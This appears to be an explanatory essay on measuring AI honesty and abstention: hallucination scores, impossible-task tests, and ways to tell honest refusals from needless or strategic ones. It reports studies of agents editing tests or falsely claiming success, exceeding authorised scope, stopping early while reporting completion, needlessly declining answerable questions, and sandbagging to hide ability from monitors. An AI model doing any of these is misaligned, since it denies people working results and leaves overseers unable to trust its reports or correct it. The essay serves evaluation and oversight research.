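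OpenAI's newest models guess far more. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. If Astra got about 68% of questions right, as Fable 5.1 did, it answered about 19% of all questions wrongly and declined to answer, or only partly answered, about 13%.

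Memorised questions probably do not explain these results. Companies might train on published questions, but scores on the public and private ones were almost identical across 86 models. However, a product's score can reflect more than one model. For Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 9% of the questions. Anthropic's service passes requests to an older model when its safety filters flag them.

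### Learning more and admitting less

Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5, but their net scores were the same at λ = 1. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original questions. Per hundred questions, it got 1.8 more right and 1.8 more wrong than Fable 5, so it scores lower with any larger penalty for wrong answers. Claude Opus 5 changed in a similar way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, the model's net score rose 7 points over Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was unsure.

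A model's accuracy and its willingness to pass can change independently. Training on more text helps a model answer more questions correctly because it learns more facts. To pass at the right times, the model has to recognise which facts it lacks, and more text need not help with that. A company can also raise accuracy without teaching the model anything, by making it guess on questions where it used to pass.

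Jackson and colleagues found models with every combination of high or low knowledge and high or low hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B had relatively little knowledge but low hallucination rates. The researchers suggest that such models may suit systems that can look things up, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can send the question to a search tool.

Part of the movement comes from how the hallucination rate is calculated, which is wrong answers divided by all questions the model got wrong or passed on. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong, and passes on 40. Its rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it passed on, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong and passes on 10. Its rate doubles to 67%, although it makes no new errors. A rising rate can therefore mean that a model is guessing more, or that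 it has learned the answers to questions it used to pass on. For Fable 5.1, wrong answers rose from about 22% to 24% of all questions, so the model was making more errors.

This quirk carries over into the company's headline ranking. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 of the index's 100 points. Up to 5 more depend on the share of questions the model did not answer wrongly, among those it did not get right. A model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 passes per hundred questions would score 6.80 + 1.56 = 8.36 points. Turning one of its errors into a pass would raise that to 8.52. Turning one of its passes into a right answer instead would lower the score from 8.36 to 8.35.

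So a strong model gains more in this ranking by passing on a question it would have answered wrongly than by learning the answer to one it used to pass on. Most benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked in 2025 gave no credit for passing, so this ranking gives companies a reason to train models to do it. An overseer tracking a model's honesty over time should still look at wrong answers as a share of all questions, because that share stays the same when the model learns an answer it used to pass on, while accuracy rises.

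### Tasks that cannot be done as set

Testing whether a model admits that a task is impossible is different from testing whether it admits that it has forgotten a fact. An agent asked to summarise a missing file or run a broken tool may know enough about the subject to write something plausible, but the honest response is to report that the file is missing or the tool is broken.

In tests of this kind, as with the shortened problems in *AbstentionBench*, the evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer. If she removes a chart from a prompt and the model reports that sales peaked in March, the model has made that up. She also needs some prompts with the chart left in, to catch a model that always says a chart is missing.

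Contradictory tests work similarly for code. Suppose one test for the payment software requires it to reject any refund larger than the original charge, and another requires it to accept such a refund. No sound program can pass both. If an agent reports that all tests pass, it has either lied about the result or cheated, for instance by editing a test or writing code that detects which test is running. An agent that points out the contradiction has done what the engineer needs. An agent that edits a test and tells her so may have exceeded its instructions, but it has not deceived her.

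An evaluator should therefore record at least what the agent did and what it said about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a result on what agents did. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

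That is a large improvement in staying within bounds. But an agent could respect every limit and still falsely claim success, or produce a weaker result without saying that it had changed the task. The 0% figure is compatible with any rate of false claims. In the Redwood Research account of Opus 4.5, the model stopped early on large tasks and reported that it had finished.

It is also easier for a model to be honest about an impossible task if honesty doesn't lower its score. Many benchmarks for agents give an honest report of failure no more credit than a failed attempt. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, grades an agent's change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. An agent that correctly reports that it could not finish has no change to merge, so it gets the same result as one that submits broken code, and a bad change has some chance of being accepted. Artificial Analysis'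 version of Harvey LAB, a set of 120 legal tasks, removes one advantage of bluffing. It compares each document with the source material and gives no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication, even if the work meets every other requirement.

### What companies ask of their models

Companies' rules are clearer than many of these benchmarks about which outcome is preferable. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a 2024 document describing how its models should behave, ranked a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking does not determine how confident a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, a penalty of 0.1 for an error and a penalty of 100 both fit the ranking, but the model should answer above 9% confidence under the first penalty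 and only above 99% under the second.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which the company uses to shape the character and conduct of its Claude models, says that Claude may simply report that it sees no way to do a task as specified. It says this is much better than bypassing a safeguard. It also asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and gaps in its knowledge.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, similarly ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported that month. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

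Such a rule makes failure acceptable, but the model still has to report the failure. A coding agent that can't pass a test without disabling a security check complies by leaving the check in place, but it also needs to tell the engineer that the test still fails, and why. If the company's training rewards only completed tasks, the reward conflicts with the written rule. Observing the models on impossible tasks is one way to find out which affects their behaviour more.

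### Could the overseer have checked the answer?

Almost all of these tests concern what a model knows or can do. AA-Omniscience measures whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact. *AbstentionBench* mostly tests whether it notices a defect in a question, and impossible tasks test whether it admits that a job cannot be done. A model could do all of this perfectly without ever reporting that a question exceeds the oversight budget.

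Questions with no known answer come closest to over-budget questions, and models handle them well. However, they are often recognisable from their wording or their fame. An over-budget question can look ordinary, and two reviews of equal length may need very different amounts of checking. The model also has to consider who is checking. The benchmarks' scores depend on an answer key or on whether declining to answer was appropriate, so a model gains nothing by considering how much time its reader has.

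Researchers could test this more directly by asking the model to predict whether the overseer will succeed. They could plant flaws in half of 200 code changes and have a model review each one. The model would give a verdict, write the best short argument for it, and state the probability that an engineer with one hour would reach the right verdict for good reasons. Engineers who did not know where the flaws were would then spend an hour on each change. The researchers could score the model's predictions with the Brier score, as they would score its confidence in its own answers.

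This would take 200 hours of engineers' time for one model, which helps to explain why evaluators prefer questions that a program can mark. The engineers would also have to give reasons for their verdicts, since a guess would be right half the time. The model could make its own forecast of failure come true by writing a confusing argument, so the researchers would have to reward it for helping the engineers as well as for predicting their results.

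## Telling honest passes from strategic or needless ones

Suppose the engineer gives a model a change of only 30 lines, and the model replies that it can't tell whether the code is safe. A colleague then finds the flaw in five minutes. The pass was needless, but the engineer has to find out why the model passed before she can correct the behavior.

### Four sources of a wrong pass

A model may pass because it underestimates its own ability. It may be responding to something in the prompt, such as a form with a box marked "unsure". It may be saving effort, like the search agents that learned to decline almost every question. Or it may know the answer and pass to look less capable, which is a form of sandbagging. Experiments have shown that language models can deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities, according to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026).

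Any of these could produce the answer "I can't tell", but they should respond differently to changes in the model's situation. The table lists the expected differences.

| Source of the pass | What should make it less common |
|---|---|
| Misjudged ability | Training the model on its record of right and wrong answers |
| A cue in the prompt | Removing the cue |
| Saved effort | A higher reward for right answers, or a lower charge for computation |
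| A wish to hide ability | Removing whatever the model stands to gain by looking weak |

Several sources can be at work in one pass, so a change that helps a little may have removed only one of them.

### An option called "Cerulean"

The effect of a cue is easy to test. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with a list of facts and a conclusion that was definitely true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding the same option to ordinary four-option questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

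The models chose "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown" when the researchers substituted these meaningless words for it. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

The researchers then removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had passed. The models got about 66% of them right, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%. The lowest figure, from GPT-5.4-nano on the harder problem set, is no better than chance. In a separate run, the researchers asked the models whether they had passed because of their own limits or because the problem had no answer. The models said the problem had no answer for 94.6–100% of the passes, although every problem had one.

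How many of the answers did the models know? Suppose a model either knows an answer or flips a coin, and let α be the share that it knows. Then

α + (1 − α)/2 = 0.66,

which gives α = 32%. Ling and colleagues call this a strict lower bound, but it depends on the assumption that there is nothing between knowing and guessing. A model that was 66% sure of every answer would get the same score without really knowing any of them. With a confidence threshold of 75%, it would even be right to pass on them all. Its explanation would still be wrong, because the doubt came from the model and not from the problem.

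The models chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of the problems whose facts left the conclusion open, so they were not choosing it blindly. Ling and colleagues suspect that the needless passes come from instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Some training examples show a model declining because a question has no answer, and others because it is too hard. Both end in the same words and receive the same reward, so training does little to teach the model the difference. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning made the two smallest models pass more often but had almost no effect on how often the versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters passed. The problem may therefore be smaller in the strongest current models.

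In the code review, a form with boxes for "clean", "flawed" and "over budget" could produce some over-budget reports just because it has a third box. To test this, the engineer could label that box "Cerulean" instead of "over budget" in half of her trials. If the model ticks "Cerulean" as often as "over budget", she learns nothing about her budget from the label.

### "This is taking too long"

Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 passes on logic puzzles. In most, the stated reason was time or effort. In another 23%, it was that the puzzle was too hard, and 5% included a specific number of cases to check.

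The models' reasons for passing changed with the penalty. At penalties of 1 and 2, they mostly cited effort and often suggested that they could succeed with more time. At a penalty of 10, they more often described the puzzle as beyond them. All of them had started as the same model, so the rewards seem to have affected the explanations as well as the passes. The size of the shift is uncertain, though, because there were only 44 examples across several penalties.

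Mohamadi and colleagues also report that penalty training produced a new kind of self-monitoring, with phrases such as "I'm stuck" that never appear without a penalty. But in one of their own excerpts, the unpenalized model wrote "I think I'm stuck here" and then gave a wrong answer. On that puzzle it was wrong in 48.4% of attempts, while the model trained with a penalty of 1 was wrong in 7.8% and passed in 70.3%. The penalty may have changed what the model did when it got stuck more than whether it noticed.

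"I could solve this with more time" resembles an over-budget report. Both cite a limit to excuse the model from answering, and claim something about what would happen if that limit were larger. But the puzzle models were limited by their own computation, while an over-budget report concerns the overseer's capacity to check the answer.

A model's token limit is much easier to extend than an overseer's time. An overseer can raise the limit from 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and ask again. If the model now solves the puzzle, its claim that it lacked space was probably true. If it stops after 3,000 tokens both times, it wasn't short of space. She should also repeat the question under the old limit, because one of these models answered most of the questions it had passed on when simply asked again. To test an over-budget report in the same way, the company would have to give an engineer a week instead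 of an hour, along with the model's best argument, and see whether she could reach a well-founded verdict.

### Which parts of a model decide to pass

If a model's words are a poor guide to its reasons, its internal activity might be a better one. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that determine whether a model answers. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using answerable and unanswerable questions.

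Before a model writes its first token, it scores every token it could write. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that usually begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among those that begin a pass, such as "Unfortunately". A positive difference predicts an answer and a negative one predicts a pass. These predictions were correct in 97.6% of cases.

To find the components behind this difference, the researchers gave each candidate component a dial that could turn its output down to zero. They trained the dials to raise the difference on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, pushing every dial toward fully on the first time and fully off the second. Just under half of the dials followed the push. The circuit consists of the components whose dials resisted it, a median of 5.2% of each model's components.

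Components that favour answering tended to come earlier in the model, and those that favour passing came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. On average, the models leaned toward answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Multiplying the outputs of the answer-favouring components by 1,000 reduced needless passes from 32% to under 1%. Doing the same to the pass-favouring components reduced answers to unanswerable questions only from about 30% to 26%.

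The two groups are less distinct than their names suggest. Removing the answer-favouring components mostly turned passes into answers, when it should have made the models pass more often. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also help the models tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

A small classifier based on the circuit's activity was correct 81.4% of the time about whether to answer, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own first-token preference. It also cut needless passes from 32% to 12.7%. An overseer could use such a classifier to flag a pass if the activity resembles that of a model facing an answerable question.

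But she could not use the classifier to check an over-budget report. Nguyen and colleagues trained it to detect whether a question has an answer, and the question about the 40,000-line change has one, so the classifier might well flag an honest over-budget report as a needless pass. To train a better one, she would need examples of true and false over-budget reports, which she lacks. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe had a similar limitation.

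Internal activity can also show that a model is about to pass without showing why. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) added a fixed pattern to the activations of five models as they read answerable questions. Four of the models then passed on 94–99% of the questions, while random patterns had little effect. The pattern could therefore cause a pass even when the model could answer. None of this work examined models with a motive for hiding what they know, so the same signals may not expose such a model.

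### Forcing an answer

The simplest test is to remove the option to pass, as Ling and colleagues did. If the model then scores well above chance, it could answer more questions than its passes suggested, whereas a score at chance means it was probably guessing.

A score well below chance is the most suspicious result, because a model has to know the right answers to avoid them so reliably. Suppose the engineer makes the model give a verdict on each of 200 small changes, half of them flawed. A model that guessed would get about 100 right, and would get 80 or fewer right only about once in 350 tries. Psychologists use this principle to detect patients who fake memory loss. But *Below-Chance Blindness* tested small models and found that deliberate underperformance did not produce the expected low scores. A model that hides its ability by answering at random would also look just like one that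 doesn't know the answers.

The test also requires someone to grade the forced answers, so it can reveal needless passes on small changes but not on the one that is too large to check.

### Offering more time

Extra time is an imperfect test because agents do not always use it. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for set periods, with the longest typically 16 times the shortest. More time rarely changed the score. Some agents went back over finished work or slept until the period ended. On one task, though, Anthropic's Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

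A longer limit can also change how hard a model tries from the start. According to *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 reads its deadline early and paces its work to fit. If it succeeds with a longer deadline, the reason may be the extra time itself or a more thorough plan. The engineer could distinguish these by telling the model about the longer limit at the start of some runs, and in others offering the extension only after it passes.

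Many agents stop for reasons other than running out of budget. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, 71% of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Only 219 reached the limit on actions. The agents that stopped early were not passing, and they often reported that the case was complete. More budget would probably not have helped them.

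A model could hide its ability by using up the extra time without making progress. From the outside, the problem would look hard.

### Changing the stakes or the model

An overseer can help tell why a model passes by changing the points for right answers, wrong answers and passes. A model that passes because it is unsure should answer more often when errors lose fewer points. A model that passes to save effort should respond to a larger reward for being right. If a model is hiding its ability, its pass rate may depend more on what it expects people to do with the results than on the scoring.

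A model that responds to none of these changes is hard to interpret. Released models barely changed their pass rates when Mohamadi and colleagues stated larger penalties in the prompt, though nothing suggests those models were hiding anything. A strategic model could therefore look normal by keeping its pass rate steady.

Comparing similar models trained with and without a penalty gives clearer results. If the penalized model passed at random, the unpenalized model would do as well on the passed questions as on the rest. On the medical exam questions, the unpenalized model got 50.1% right overall but only 37.6% of those that the model trained with a penalty of 1 had passed on. The penalized model was therefore choosing its passes with some skill, although the unpenalized model could answer more than a third of those questions.

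This comparison can show that a pass was needless, but not what caused it. It also fails if both models hide the same ability, which two versions of one model could easily do, since they share most of their training. The newest and strongest model may have no equal to compare it with.

### A separate reward for admitting it

An overseer can ask a model why it passed, but the answer is unreliable if the model has no particular reason to be accurate. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on six, while three other models made no false confessions.

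*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method OpenAI has tried, in which the model first does its task and then writes a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and can earn more by admitting it.

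The method relies on honest admissions being easier to verify than good work. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick has the higher expected reward. Suppose also that falsely denying the trick would fool the judge of the confession half the time. If pointing to the line of code that tricks the tests would convince the judge more often than that, admitting the trick earns more expected reward than denying it.

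In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with an exact number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, which made the judge worse at spotting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100% because the judge could easily confirm a failure once the model had pointed it out.

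A similar reward could expose some needless passes. A model that knew of a flaw in the code could admit this and supply the input that triggers it, which the engineer could check in a minute. If the model had never opened the files, the engineer could confirm its admission from a log. But a model that passed honestly has no comparable evidence that its denial is true. If judges accept proven admissions more often than true denials, the model could earn more reward by passing needlessly and then admitting it. To avoid this, the engineer should use the second reward to train only the confession, not the pass before it.

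*Split Personality Training* (2026) makes this separation stricter. It puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its main task, so training the reporter cannot change how the model does that task. OpenAI's version trains the same weights for both the task and the reporting.

Confessions are least reliable when the model is mistaken. Barak and colleagues found that models more often failed to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. A model that underestimates its own ability would sincerely report that its pass was justified, like the models that blamed the logic problems.

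Confession training seemed to worsen results on a test for sandbagging. When the researchers read the failures, most were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid the consequences of a high score. An overseer would learn about the behaviour from such a confession but not about the motive, and the motive separates strategic passing from the other three sources. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions the overseer thought to ask.

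### Does strategic passing arise by itself?

So far there is little evidence that models pass strategically in ordinary use. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) argues that prompt cues about a test's consequences can lead models to underperform, even if nobody trained them to deceive. Strategic passing could plausibly arise in the same way. But the researchers deliberately strengthened those cues, so their results don't show how often ordinary prompts have the same effect.

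Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring found no sandbagging. The same monitoring caught other unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions, so it can detect some rare events. A strategic pass may be harder to detect because it can look like ordinary caution.

For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a check it called "lightweight" on 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. Another model graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. Even if a perfect grader found none, the true rate of such behavior could be as high as about 0.3%, by the same calculation that bounds a model's error rate. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's view that a model that sandbagged would probably mention it at some point in its visible reasoning. He doubts that this will remain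 true, and expects it to fail when the danger is greatest.

The evidence for the more ordinary sources is much stronger. Researchers have produced needless passes by adding a meaningless option, setting a high penalty and rewarding every pass. If strategic passes are rare, even a good test will mostly flag ordinary ones. For example, if one needless pass in 1,000 were strategic, and a test flagged 90% of those and 5% of the others, fewer than 2% of the flagged passes would be strategic. When the engineer finds a needless pass, she should therefore check her prompt and reward first. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities has more reason to keep looking, because a single hidden ability could lead it to release the model with too few safeguards.
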